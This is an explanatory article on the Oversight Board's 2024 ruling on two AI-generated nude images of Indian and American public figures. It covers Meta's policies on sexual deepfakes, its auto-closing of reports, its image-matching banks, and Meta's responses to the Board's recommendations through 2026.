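# The Oversight Board's July 2024 ruling on AI-generated nude images of public figures

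## The Oversight Board and Meta's rules on sexual images in 2024

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) is a ruling on two AI-generated nude images that users posted to Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns. One image resembled a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. Meta funds the Board but does not run it, and the Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts. In the ruling, published on 25 July 2024, the Board found that both images broke Meta's rules. Meta had automatically removed the image resembling the American woman but left up the one resembling the Indian woman until the Board took the case. The Board also asked Meta to reword the rule that both images had broken and move it into a different policy.

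The Board withheld the names of both women "to prevent further harm or risk of gender-based harassment," according to a representative quoted in *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (Williams, 2024).

### Deepfake intimate images

A deepfake intimate image is a synthetic or altered image that shows a real person nude or in a sexualized way. The body may be someone else's or entirely synthetic. Specialists distinguish these images from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which usually means real intimate photographs and videos shared without the consent of the person shown. The Board treats both as image-based sexual abuse. Whether an image counts as sexualized depends partly on where the person lives. The human rights organisation Witness told the Board about a deepfake of a female politician from Bangladesh in a bikini, which could be especially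 harmful there but might not break any rule elsewhere.

AI tools can make a realistic fake from fewer source pictures than were needed before. Women in International Security, an organisation the Board cited, concluded that practically anyone who has posted a picture of themselves online is at some risk. Williams also pointed to the spread of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images.

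The counts of deepfake videos cited in the ruling are now dated. The AI firm Deeptrace analysed 15,000 deepfake videos found online in September 2019. It classed 96% as pornographic, and 99% of those put the faces of female celebrities onto pornographic performers. In 2023 the website Home Security Heroes reported that the number of deepfake videos online had grown by 550% since 2019, that 98% of them were sexualized depictions, and that 99% of the people targeted were women. Both counts cover videos, whereas the two posts before the Board were still images, and neither count is specific to Meta's platforms. They are decent evidence of who is targeted, but a poor guide to how many such images an Instagram or Facebook user is likely to see.

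Celebrities dominated Deeptrace's sample, but the Board listed reports of fakes depicting female politicians in Bangladesh, Pakistan, Italy, the United States, Northern Ireland and Ukraine. It also noted incidents targeting children and young teenagers in the United States and Spain.

Most of the evidence on harm concerns image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes deepfakes. *Adult Online Hate, Harassment and Abuse*, a 2019 British report, drew on studies in which victims described shame, helplessness, self-blame, paranoia and isolation. Researchers cited by the Board suggested that sexual deepfakes may do as much harm as real images, but had not measured this. In some places, such images can also lead to violence. In the Kohistan region of Pakistan, an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after a digitally altered photograph of her with a man went viral.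 Going to the authorities can cause further harm. Breakthrough Trust, an Indian charity, told the Board that police and courts often ask women why they put their pictures on the internet, even when the images are fake. Many people who wrote to the Board wanted platforms to act first because the law might move too slowly to stop an image from spreading.

### How the Board works

Meta and a group of trustees signed the agreement that created the Board's trust, an intermediary between the company and the Board, in October 2019. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta funds the trust and appoints its trustees, and the trustees approve the Board's budget and formally appoint its eleven to forty members. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how that member decided a case.

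Meta cannot take back money it has already paid to the Oversight Board, so the Board will not lose those funds after an unwelcome ruling. The Board is less protected when the next payment is due, because Meta decides the amount. Meta contributed $130 million at the start and later another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced further money to keep it running through 2028, and heise online reported the sum as $13 million in *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, described unresolved talks between Meta and the Board about the Board's future role. Williams's description of the Board as "quasi-independent" seems about right.

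A case usually begins with an ordinary user. Either the person who posted something or a person who reported it can go to the Board, but only after exhausting Meta's own appeals. In the 2024 ruling, one of the two users had reported an image and wanted it removed, and the other had posted an image and wanted it restored. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), an edition from the year after the ruling, the user has fifteen days from Meta's final decision to submit the case. A committee of Board members then selects cases for their importance and value as precedent. Tolomia put the total at more than 200 binding rulings in roughly five years, or about forty a year for platforms with billions of users.

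Each standard case goes to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board keeps the panel's names secret for the members' safety. Meta supplies the history of the post and the reasons for its decision, and the panel can ask the company further questions, consult outside experts and commission research. In the 2024 cases, Meta answered all 13 of the Board's questions, and the Board received 88 public comments that met its terms. The panel deliberates in private, and every member has to vote. It then drafts a decision, including any dissenting views, and sends it to the whole Board. The decision becomes final if a majority of the Board approves it, but a majority can instead send the case to a new panel.

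The Board judges Meta's conduct against the company's published content rules, called the Community Standards, its stated values and its human rights responsibilities. To assess the last of these, the Board uses a test that international law applies to governments. A restriction on expression must be based on a clear and accessible rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and go no further than that aim requires. The 2024 ruling relied heavily on the requirement for a clear rule.

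The Board's binding power over Meta is narrow. When the Board decides that a post should be removed or restored, the current bylaws give Meta seven days to comply, unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also check for identical posts in a parallel context and act on them where it has the technical means. The Board can only recommend broader changes. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within sixty days, but it may decline to follow it.

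In practice, Meta accepts many of the Board's recommendations. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counted 326 recommendations to which Meta had responded by the end of 2025, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the share that Meta had implemented at about 75%. That percentage depends on what counts as implementation, which the Board tries to settle beforehand by writing a test next to each recommendation. For one of the 2024 recommendations, the test was whether Meta had removed a particular word from its public rules.

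### Three policies on fake nudes

In 2024 Meta could remove a fake nude of an adult under any of three policies. The policies differed in what a reviewer had to establish and in the consequences for the person who posted the image.

| Policy | What Meta banned | Signal of non-consent needed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and Harassment | "Derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" of anyone, public figures included | No; Meta presumed that the person did not want the image | Removal and ordinary strikes |
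| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | Listed kinds of nudity and sexual activity, with exceptions such as breastfeeding | No; consent made no difference | Removal and ordinary strikes |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation | NCII that met three conditions, among other content | Yes, at least one | Removal and strikes, with extra restrictions possible from the first strike |

A strike is a mark against an account, and Meta does not add one for every removal. The current scale in Meta's *Restricting accounts* is lenient at the lower end. A user with seven strikes cannot post for one day, and a user with ten or more cannot post for 30 days. For violations of its more severe policies, which include adult sexual exploitation, Meta may add longer restrictions on features such as advertising and live video. Before the ruling, Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) also listed sexual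 exploitation among the violations with immediate consequences, up to the loss of the account in severe cases. The policy Meta applied could therefore matter a good deal to the person who posted a fake, even though the image came down either way.

The NCII rule sits inside the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy. As it stood in 2024, Meta removed an image under this rule only if all three of these conditions held:

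1. The image was non-commercial or came from a private setting.
2. The person in it was nude or nearly nude, was engaged in sexual activity, or was in a sexual pose.
3. At least one accepted signal pointed to a lack of consent.

Meta accepted four signals of non-consent. The first was a vengeful context, for instance in the caption, the comments or the title of the page. The second was an independent source, such as a police record or a media report confirming a leak. The third was a visible match between the person reporting the image and the person shown, and the fourth was a match between their names.

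These conditions suit a private photograph leaked by a former partner. They suit a fake less well, since software can make one from a holiday picture with no private setting involved, and the poster may be trying to make money from it. The rule still covered some fakes. Meta told the Board that its internal definition of intimate imagery at the time included manipulated images of people in a private setting. A non-commercial fake could also satisfy the first condition wherever the picture came from, because that condition used the word "or". Meta has since changed the wording, and its current *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy requires an image to be both non-commercial and from a private setting.

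The rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" has a different origin. Meta announced it for public figures in October 2021, in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, as part of a wider ban on degrading and sexualized attacks. The company generally allows harsher talk about public figures than about private people, and its current definition of a public figure includes politicians, people who receive substantial news coverage and anyone with more than a million followers. By 2024 the photoshop rule belonged to a tier of protections that covered everyone, so a woman's fame did not reduce her protection under it.

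The public text of the rule did not explain its terms. Meta defined them in internal guidance for its moderators as content edited to sexualize it in ways "likely to be unwanted by the target and thus perceived as derogatory". The example was a real person's head on a nude or nearly nude body. Under this definition, an image could be derogatory without an insulting caption or any intent to hurt, because Meta inferred the insult from the likely lack of consent. Users could not have learned this from the published rule alone.

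Moderators did have to conclude that the image was manipulated. Meta told the Board that it judged this case by case, using clues in the post and outside sources such as fact-checkers, credible media and its "Trusted Partners", which are organisations that advise it on harmful content.

Suppose someone posts a fake nude of a private person with a neutral caption, and a friend of hers reports it. The press has not covered the image, and the friend neither looks like her nor shares her name. The NCII rule does not apply, even if the image is obviously fake, because none of the signals it requires is present. The photoshop rule applies if the moderator can tell that the image is fake. Otherwise, only the nudity policy is left, and the outcome depends on which parts of the body are visible.

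In May 2024, two months before the ruling, Meta clarified that its nudity policy covers all "photorealistic imagery" and that it presumes an image to be photorealistic when this is unclear. The Board took this to mean that Meta would remove any realistic AI-generated image of a real person that contained banned nudity or sexual activity, unless an exception applied. Moderators no longer had to work out whether an image was a photograph or AI-generated. Meta now removes AI-generated nudity whether or not the image looks real, according to the current text of its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy. It age-gates some milder material, such as near nudity, showing it only to users aged 18 or over.

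The Board welcomed the May clarification but thought it insufficient. The policy still relied on a list of body parts and acts, and a fake could show a woman without clothes yet contain nothing on the list. The Board thought the clarified text would not have changed the outcome for either post.

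## The two posts, and why only one was removed at first

Meta's system removed the image resembling the American woman because staff had already ruled against an identical copy. The image resembling the Indian woman stayed up because nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board took the case. Users filed one report and two appeals about the posts, and Meta's system closed all three without a review.

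### The Instagram post

The first image came from an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. The user posted it in a set with what was probably the source picture, and added hashtags marking it as AI-generated. Most users who reacted to it had accounts in India, according to the Oversight Board's April announcement of the two cases (2024).

Another user reported the image to Meta as pornography. This user later told the Board that they had seen explicit AI images of celebrities on Instagram and were worried because teenagers could use the platform. The Oversight Board described what followed:

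1. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it.
2. The user appealed to Meta. The system closed the appeal as well, and the image stayed up.
3. The user appealed to the Board.
4. The Board selected the case. Meta then decided that leaving the image up had been a mistake and removed it under the Bullying and Harassment policy.
5. After the Board had begun deliberating, Meta disabled the account and added the image to a media-matching bank, its store of digital fingerprints of banned images. It banked the image only after the Board asked why it had not done so.

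No moderator had decided to leave the first post up, although the Board called this outcome Meta's "original decision to leave up the post". The Board did not publish the dates of the post, the report or the removal, so it is unclear how long the image was visible. If the appeal ran for the same 48 hours as the report, the image was up for at least four days before the user could turn to the Board. Meta had taken it down by 16 April 2024, when the Board announced the cases.

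### The Facebook post

The second image appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations, with a caption naming the American woman it resembled. A different user had posted an identical image earlier, and that copy had gone to Meta's policy or subject-matter experts, who handle posts that need more than a routine review. They decided it broke the rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", removed it and added it to a bank of images for automatic matching. When the new copy went up, Meta's system matched it to the banked image and removed it without a new human decision.

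The removal may not have been instant, since some users reacted to this post. The Oversight Board noted that most of them had accounts in the United States.

The person who posted the copy appealed to Meta. After Meta's system closed the appeal, they asked the Board to restore the post. They said they had meant to entertain people, not to bully, harass or degrade anyone.

### How a media-matching bank works

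A human reviewer first finds that an image breaks a rule, and Meta's internal teams approve a request to add it to a bank. Software then converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank linked to one of the Community Standards. When someone posts an image with a matching hash, the system can remove it automatically. Meta told the Oversight Board that it organised its banks by policy, so it had no bank specifically for sexualized photoshop.

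Image matching works well against copies. Independent experts called Meta's efforts against NCII industry-leading and its image-matching technology valuable. The RATI Foundation for Social Change, an Indian organisation that helps victims of sexual violence, told the Board that it often saw many copies of the same video, all of which Meta could in principle remove by banking one fingerprint.

A bank is much less useful against a new image, because there is no stored fingerprint to match. Afzaal and Tariq (2024), in *Digital Rights Foundation Public Comment on Oversight Board Cases*, called Meta's banks "highly ineffective against newly generated deepfake content". After a fake is banked, its creator can generate another of the same woman. Afzaal and Tariq, who work for a Pakistani digital rights organisation, wanted Meta to expand its database and update it in real time. That would help Meta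 catch copies sooner, but would not help with an image nobody has reviewed yet.

They also described how users got around the nudity rules by posting deepfakes of two Pakistani public figures on Meta's platforms with stickers and emojis over the nudity. People in the comments offered or asked for links to the uncovered versions, and image matching cannot deal with those comments.

To catch new deepfakes, Meta needs either software that can recognise them or people who report them. Thakur and Allen (2024) saw problems with both in *CDT Response to the Oversight Board's call for public comments*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Detection software can carry bias from its training data, is often worse than people at judging context, and may not produce an explanation that a user could challenge on appeal. They therefore thought user reports were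 also necessary, although their own interviews suggested that reports often achieve little.

### Why Meta banked only one image

Meta gave the Oversight Board a general reason for not banking every image that breaks the photoshop rule: a bank is a "powerful enforcement tool that may carry over-enforcement risks". If staff wrongly bank an image, the system repeats the mistake for everyone who posts it, whereas a moderator who wrongly removes a single post affects one user.

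This concern is weaker here than for images whose meaning depends on how people use them. Meta's photoshop rule already presumed that the person shown did not want a sexualized fake, so a new caption would rarely make a copy acceptable. Once Meta had decided that the Indian image broke the rule, there was little doubt that it should remove identical copies too.

Meta's specific reason for treating the images differently was press coverage. Media reports indicated that the American image was circulating on social media, and Meta concluded that it needed to bank the image to limit the spread. It had no such reports about the Indian image. Coverage is some evidence that an image is spreading, but it also depends on how famous the person is and which outlets are interested. It is little help in judging the risk of over-enforcement.

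The Board's main objection was that many victims are not public figures. A fake of a private person can spread widely without news coverage, and the victim must then either put up with the copies or find and report each one. The Board called this "very resource-intensive and traumatizing". Witness had urged Meta not to place the burden of reporting on victims, especially when they had to report the same content repeatedly. The Board accepted that media reports could help with public figures but said Meta should not rely on them too heavily and needed signals that also worked for private individuals.

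The press criterion does not explain why the Indian image stayed up at first. Meta could not have banked the image before someone reviewed it, and the system had closed both the report and the appeal without review. The lack of press coverage matters only for the period after Meta removed the post and before it banked the image, when copies could still have gone up undetected.

### Strikes for people who repost

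The Oversight Board also discussed whether Meta should give a strike to everyone who shares a banked image or only to the first person who posts it. Meta did not apply strikes for matches to the bank that caught the American image, again because of the risk of over-enforcement, so the automatic match removed the post without giving the user a strike.

In RATI's experience, offenders often got around Meta's penalties by posting deepfake videos jointly from two accounts, one of them a spare. Meta would penalise only one account, and the offender would carry on with the other. Applying strikes to every account involved would make this harder.

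The Board thought that applying strikes in every instance could unfairly punish people who share a fake without knowing that it is fake or that the woman did not agree to it. Meta said that it had since changed its approach in some circumstances and that users could now appeal these decisions. The Board asked Meta to reconsider strikes in light of this change, but did not make this a formal recommendation. Appeals protect users only if someone reads them, and Meta's system had closed the appeal of the person who posted the American image.

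### Auto-closed reports and appeals

Meta told the Oversight Board that its system could close a report if its technology had not detected a high likelihood of a violation and nobody had reviewed the report within 48 hours. This rule covered every type of violation except child sexual abuse material, so reports of deepfake intimate images and non-consensual intimate imagery were eligible.

The first condition is meant to keep serious cases open, but it depends on software recognising them. The Indian image did not break Meta's nudity policy, so a system built to find banned nudity might not have flagged it. This is a guess, since Meta did not explain why its technology missed the post. In a comment published on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Witness argued that nudity alone does not reliably show whether content is intimate, and asked Meta to guarantee human review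 for every report of sexual impersonation by AI.

Many public comments in 2024 criticised auto-closing. The American Sunlight Project gave the example of a fake image of a female politician during an election, which could get hundreds of thousands of views, reach the national press and damage her standing with voters. In some countries, including India, it could also put her life in danger. The Centre for Protecting Women Online added that the harm would be worse where digital literacy is low and social media is almost the only source of news. For women targeted by such images, even a 48-hour wait for a review may be too long.

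Some evidence suggests that reporting also works badly when reports aren't closed automatically. Thakur and Allen cited interviews with women of color who had run for the US Congress in 2020. Most had used a platform's reporting tools at least once, but only one had got the platform to remove false or abusive content. The candidates described Facebook as the least responsive platform. The interviews don't show how often Meta ignores reports of deepfakes, because they covered online abuse in general and political candidates may have unusual experiences. Thakur and Allen wanted verified accounts, including those of women in public life, to have a quick route to specially trained moderators. This might have helped the two women in these cases, but it wouldn't help people without verified accounts.

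The Board considered whether Meta should exempt deepfake intimate images and NCII from auto-closing. It recommended no change because it did not know enough about how Meta used auto-closing across its other policies and accepted that a platform of this size needs some automation. It said only that the practice could have a significant effect on human rights and required "careful risk assessment and mitigation".

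This was a cautious position. Meta already exempted child sexual abuse material, so it could evidently treat one kind of report differently, but a second exemption would have been harder to design than it sounds. The user in the Indian case had reported the post as "pornography", so an exemption limited to reports of intimate images shared without consent might not have covered that report. Exempting all pornography reports would have covered it but sent many more posts to human reviewers.

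In an earlier case about Holocaust denial, the Oversight Board learned that Meta had automatically closed a user's appeal in May 2023 and was still applying automation policies from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Board asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all those policies, and Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post* lists this recommendation as "Implementing in Full". Ending them would not necessarily end the automatic closure of appeals, since Meta described the 48-hour rule in the 2024 cases without linking it to the pandemic.

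Two years later, in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Board again found that user reports had not received timely human review. It repeated its concern but did not say whether the 48-hour rule still applied. Legal deadlines have become stricter in the meantime. A US law signed in 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of being notified, and India requires them to remove non-consensual sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint. Closing valid complaints unread after 48 hours would be hard to reconcile with either deadline.

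### Whether Meta treated the two countries differently

The Board chose the two cases partly to examine this question. Its co-chair, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said Meta moderates some markets and languages faster and more effectively than others, and that the Board wanted to see "whether Meta is protecting all women globally in a fair way", as Williams reported. Neowin's *US is not the world* also presented the cases as a test of whether Meta moderates to the same standard worldwide.

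Afzaal and Tariq thought the difference might be due to the women's ethnicity and identity. They contrasted Meta's urgency over the American image with its delay over the Indian one, and noted that the Indian account had carried several similar images for a long time without Meta flagging it.

The two posts are not a fair comparison, however, because the Facebook post repeated an image that Meta had already reviewed, while the Instagram post was apparently new to Meta's reviewers. Comparing the Instagram post with the first copy of the American image would be more informative, but the Oversight Board did not publish how long that copy stayed up or what brought it to the experts' attention. Meta also automatically closed appeals in both cases, and the rule it described did not distinguish between countries. Its penalty was eventually harsher in the Indian case, where it disabled the account.

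Unequal treatment is still plausible. If Meta notices the American press more readily than the Indian press, a test based on media reports will favour American women even though it never mentions nationality. Meta could also have fewer reviewers for some languages, which would leave more reports unread after 48 hours. The Board published no figures on either point and made no finding that Meta protected Indian women less well. Two hand-picked cases could not have established that. Removal times and the share of reports closed without review, broken down by country and language, would be much better evidence. Witness asked for such data in its 2026 comment on the Oversight Board's portal.

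Even if Meta acted equally fast everywhere, the harm would not be the same. Afzaal and Tariq argued that a leaked or fabricated image exposes a South Asian woman to more scrutiny than an American woman, because many people treat her body as a matter of family honour. They mentioned suicides and honour killings that followed the release of explicit photographs. They therefore wanted Meta to give such cases higher priority in countries where the danger is greater.

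The Board received 88 public comments: 30 from the United States and Canada, 24 from Central and South Asia, 15 from Europe, 14 from Asia Pacific and Oceania, and five from Latin America and the Caribbean. It counted none from Africa or the Middle East.

### The ruling on the two posts

The Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave up the Indian image and upheld its decision to remove the American one. Both images were already down, so the binding part of the ruling did not change what users could see. By then, Meta agreed that both posts broke the photoshop rule. Meta said it welcomed the Board's recommendations and was reviewing them, according to ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update*.

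The Board found that both images clearly combined a real woman's face with a nude or nearly nude body that was not hers. There were also signs of AI in the context. The Indian image had hashtags suggesting it was AI-generated and came from an account devoted to such pictures, while the American image was posted in a group for AI creations. Meta had also considered the American image's colouring, texture and clarity, and press reports about similar fakes.

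The American image also broke the Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity policy because it showed someone squeezing the woman's breast, which the policy lists as banned sexual activity. The Indian image showed the woman from behind. The policy bans fully nude close-ups of buttocks, but the image did not meet Meta's definition of a close-up, so the Board agreed that the policy allowed it.

The Board concluded from this that Meta's existing rules would not lead it to remove a similar image posted without hashtags or other obvious signs of AI. The account that posted the Indian image had made enforcement easier by being open about its use of AI, and someone who wanted viewers to believe the picture was real would have been harder to stop.

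### Why the Board rejected a label

The Board then applied its human rights test. It criticized the photoshop rule as unclear, but found that removing both images served a legitimate aim and was necessary and proportionate.

The aim was to protect the rights of others, a permitted reason to restrict expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Oversight Board named the rights to physical and mental health, freedom from discrimination, and privacy, which includes a person's ability to decide how others make and release images of her.

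To pass the necessity step, a restriction must be able to protect those rights and be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and its harms must not outweigh the protection it provides. A label is less intrusive than removal, and the Board had recommended labels in an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, where the concern was that viewers might be misled. A sexual deepfake harms the woman when people share and look at it, even if they know it is fake, so the Board concluded that a label would not be enough.

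The facts of the two cases support this. The Indian image already had hashtags that, much like a label, indicated it was AI-generated, and members of the Facebook group would have expected AI images. Those disclosures did not give either woman any control over the use of her likeness. Labels may still help prevent confusion and misinformation, which is why Afzaal and Tariq wanted Meta to mark AI-generated content. They also asked for stronger measures against deepfakes.

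The Board was less thorough about other alternatives. It called removal the only effective way to protect victims, but in 2024 it did not separately examine age-gating or measures to show a post to fewer people. Age-gating would have addressed the reporting user's concern about teenagers on Instagram, but it would have done little for the woman because every adult could still have seen the image.

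Meta judged that both posts had minimal creative value. It inferred from the captions and hashtags that the intent was "sexual rather than artistic", and argued that abuse of public figures leads them to censor themselves and silences people who witness it. The Board recognised that presuming sexual AI images were made without consent would occasionally lead Meta to remove one that the person shown had agreed to. It took this risk seriously, having criticised Meta in earlier cases for removing permitted nudity, including posts about breast cancer symptoms. But Meta already made the same presumption under the photoshop rule, and the Board considered the harm to victims severe enough to justify removal.

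## The dispute over "derogatory", "photoshop" and consent

Meta and the Oversight Board agreed that both images broke the rule on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". They disagreed about which policy the rule belonged in and whether it should mention consent. In July 2024, the Board made four recommendations on the wording and placement of Meta's rules. By late 2026, Meta appeared to have carried out one of them, replacing the word "photoshop".

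### Why the Board found the rule unclear

The Oversight Board's human rights test requires a rule to be clear to users and to give moderators enough guidance to tell banned content from permitted content. The Board found that the phrase "derogatory sexualized photoshop" should have been clear to the two people who posted these images, but was not clear enough to users in general.

To justify the removals, the Board had to find that the two users should have understood the term, because a rule too vague for them would have failed the test. It did not explain why they should have understood it. The person who posted the American image said they had not meant to degrade anyone, and someone without that intention could easily think "derogatory" did not apply to them.

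The best evidence of wider confusion came from the RATI Foundation, which helps victims get AI-generated sexual images taken off Meta's platforms. RATI told the Oversight Board that it had never heard of the photoshop rule. It had reported such images under the policies on nudity, child exploitation and adult sexual exploitation, but never under Bullying and Harassment. If an organisation that does this work did not know the rule, most users probably did not either.

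### Replacing "photoshop"

The change to "photoshop" was the least disputed. The Oversight Board called the word dated and too narrow. The word can now refer to editing in any program, but it still suggests that a person edited a picture by hand, whereas generative AI can alter a picture automatically or create a new one.

Meta promised to implement the recommendation in full in its September 2024 reply, *Explicit AI Images Bundle* (2024). It was slow to change the published text, and still described the work as in progress when the Oversight Board issued its second ruling on sexualized deepfakes in June 2026.

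By late July 2026, the rule in Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* covered "derogatory sexualized drawings or digitally created/altered content". This appears to meet the Board's test that a more general term replace "photoshop" in the public rule. The British English version still had the old wording in August, so the wording users saw depended on their language settings.

### Moving the rule to the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy

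The Oversight Board wanted Meta to move the rule from its Bullying and Harassment policy to its Adult Sexual Exploitation policy, alongside the NCII rule. It thought people looking at either image would be unlikely to see it as bullying. The placement was especially confusing for the Indian image, which Meta would have allowed if the woman had agreed to it. The Board also suggested renaming the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy "Non-Consensual Sexual Content".

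The Board's other reason was that a rule against bullying implies that people post these images to attack someone. Research it commissioned found that some do, but that others want to build an audience, make money from a page or send users to pornography sites. The Board also cited a 2020 study by Powell and colleagues, in which people who had committed image-based sexual abuse often said they did it for fun, to flirt or to trade images.

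Meta did not expect to move the photoshop rule. It said that the two policies address different harms and that derogatory, sexualized content is not always exploitative, citing political and social commentary with sexualized elements as an example. It added that the stricter penalties for adult sexual exploitation might be disproportionate for some content covered by the photoshop rule.

The satire example is weaker than it appears. Meta removes satire that breaks the photoshop rule whichever policy contains the rule, so keeping it in Bullying and Harassment only protects the person who posted the satire from a harsher penalty. That concern is reasonable, because someone who mocks a politician by putting his head on a nude body has probably done less harm than someone who leaks a former partner's photographs. But Meta also sets the penalties, so it could have moved the rule and kept ordinary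 strikes for milder cases.

In its ruling, the Board had not discussed the difference in penalties or said what should happen to drawings. The same rule covers drawings, which are a common form of political satire.

### "Derogatory" or "non-consensual"

Meta's internal guidance used "derogatory" to mean that the person shown probably did not want the image. The Oversight Board thought "non-consensual" would express this more clearly.

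Meta replied that the photoshop rule did not require any specific sign that the person had refused consent. It argued that requiring one "would narrow the scope and enforcement of the policy".

If "non-consensual" meant what it means in the NCII rule, a moderator who recognised a sexualized fake would also need a signal of non-consent before removing it.

However, the Board had asked for a different word in the public rule, not for Meta to require such a signal. Meta could have adopted the word and still presumed that people do not want sexualized fakes of themselves. The rule would become narrower only if Meta also chose to require the signal.

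Meta's worry has some basis in its rules, which often require evidence when they refer to consent. The NCII rule is one example. Another is its separate ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, which need not be sexual and is banned only when the person targeted reports it. A moderator used to these rules might read "non-consensual" as requiring proof.

Meta could prevent this misunderstanding by adding a sentence to its public policy saying that it presumes people have not consented to sexualized fakes of themselves, and that nobody has to prove they did not consent. Users would then know what the rule meant, and moderators would remove the same posts as before.

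### Treating AI manipulation as a signal of non-consent

When the Oversight Board asked Meta about combining the rules, Meta said the two kinds of content were very different because only the NCII rule required a signal of non-consent. The Board called this requirement "an enforcement choice" that Meta could change.

It recommended two changes to the NCII rule:

- Context showing that an image is AI-generated or manipulated would count as a signal of non-consent.
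- An image with this context would no longer have to be "non-commercial or produced in a private setting".

A hashtag identifying a nude image of a real woman as AI-generated would then satisfy the consent condition. She would not have to report the image, and it would not matter whether the source picture was taken in her home or on a public beach.

This largely answers Meta's objection that the rule would become narrower. Moderators must already recognise an image as manipulated to apply the photoshop rule. If that finding also counted as evidence of non-consent, they would not have to prove anything else. The Board accepted that the new rule would miss some AI-generated images, as the existing one did. It hoped that combining the rules would let Meta apply to deepfakes the methods that had been relatively successful against non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

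But the change would make Meta's concern about penalties more pressing. Meta applies the stricter penalties when an image breaks both policies. With the new signal, most recognisable sexualized fakes of real people, including some satire, would break the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy. Meta would face this problem even if it left the photoshop rule where it was. The Board's proposal therefore needed a plan for penalties, which the ruling did not provide.

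Meta promised only to assess whether the new signal was feasible. It said it wanted to leave room for people to share AI-made or AI-edited images for "empowerment, art, or entertainment". Entertainment is a poor argument because it has no bearing on whether the woman consented, and it was also the stated purpose of the person who posted the American image.

A better example for Meta would be an adult who posts a sexualized AI image she made of herself. The new signal would wrongly count as evidence that she had not consented. Meta could already wrongly remove her post under its existing presumption about sexualized fakes, so the main additional harm would be a harsher penalty. An appeal could correct that if someone reviewed it.

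### Why the Board did not presume non-consent for all intimate images

The Oversight Board also considered having Meta presume that all intimate imagery, real or fake, was non-consensual. It rejected this much broader change because Meta would probably remove a great deal of permitted content, and because the automated tools Meta relies on could not apply such a presumption.

The NCII definition covers near nudity and sexual poses as well as full nudity, so the presumption of non-consent would apply to many pictures that adults post of themselves. Meta would need evidence that these people had agreed, and a photograph rarely contains any. Software can match a picture to a known image, but it cannot determine whether the person in a new picture agreed to have it posted.

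A presumption of non-consent is much easier to defend for sexualized deepfakes than for intimate photographs in general, because the person in a deepfake never posed for the image. The Board is a little inconsistent about what Meta currently presumes. When discussing the broader change, it says Meta presumes consent for both kinds of image, but elsewhere it acknowledges that Meta already presumes sexualized fakes to be unwanted.

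In March 2026 the Oversight Board consulted advocacy organisations, academics and other experts. They went further than the Board had, suggesting that platforms should presume non-consent because of the risk of serious harm. Leaving up one abusive image will usually do more damage than wrongly removing one permitted picture. But presuming non-consent for all intimate images could lead to so many wrongful removals that this comparison does not show whether platforms should do it.

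### The October 2025 edits

Meta responded to the proposals on placement and consent by editing its Adult Sexual Exploitation policy in October 2025. It added the note "this includes digitally created or AI-generated imagery" to the NCII condition on nudity and sexual poses. Moderators were already supposed to know that some manipulated images counted, because Meta's internal definition had included them in 2024. The edit made the rule clearer to users, but moderators still needed a separate signal of non-consent.

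The other relevant edit, made in October, added the popular name "nudify" apps to an existing rule. Meta already banned promoting services that make non-consensual intimate imagery, or offering to use them to make it. A later edit extended the rule to "AI kissing" apps, which generate images of people kissing.

The ban applies even if a post contains no intimate image, so Meta can use it against an advertisement or a set of instructions. It does not cover a fake merely because someone made it with a nudify app. Separately from its content rules, Meta announced in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong. It wanted to stop the firm from advertising on its platforms after the firm had repeatedly tried to get around its ad review.

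Restricting these advertisements is sensible and could reduce the number of fakes people make, but the Board did not ask for it in any of its four recommendations. Meta still cited the line on nudify apps when it marked two of those recommendations complete.

### From "or" to "and"

Meta also made the first NCII condition stricter by changing "or" to "and", so an image must now be both non-commercial and produced in a private setting. Meta's change log shows this edit in an undated redraft that came before the October 2025 edits. The note on the redraft lists other changes, including a clarification of which independent sources count, but not this one.

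Read literally, the new wording excludes two kinds of fake that the old condition could cover. One is an image shared for free that does not come from a private setting, such as a fake made from a beach photograph. The other is an image with a private setting that someone posts to make money. Moderators may have internal guidance that softens this effect, but a user reading the public rule would not know about it.

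The Board asked Meta to drop the condition for AI-generated and manipulated images. In 2024, Meta said it would explore clarifying the condition and consider adapting it to how people create and share altered sexual content. By 2026, the published condition was harder for a deepfake to meet.

### What Meta did with the four recommendations

Meta and the Oversight Board describe the results differently. Meta gave each recommendation a commitment level and a progress status in its update for the second half of 2025, which Turner released in March 2026. That update appears to be the latest Meta has published on the recommendations. The Board gave its own assessment in June.

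| Recommendation | Meta, September 2024 | Meta, second half of 2025 | Board, June 2026 | Published rules by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the rule to Adult Sexual Exploitation | Assessing feasibility | Implementing in part; complete | Reframed | Still in Bullying and Harassment |
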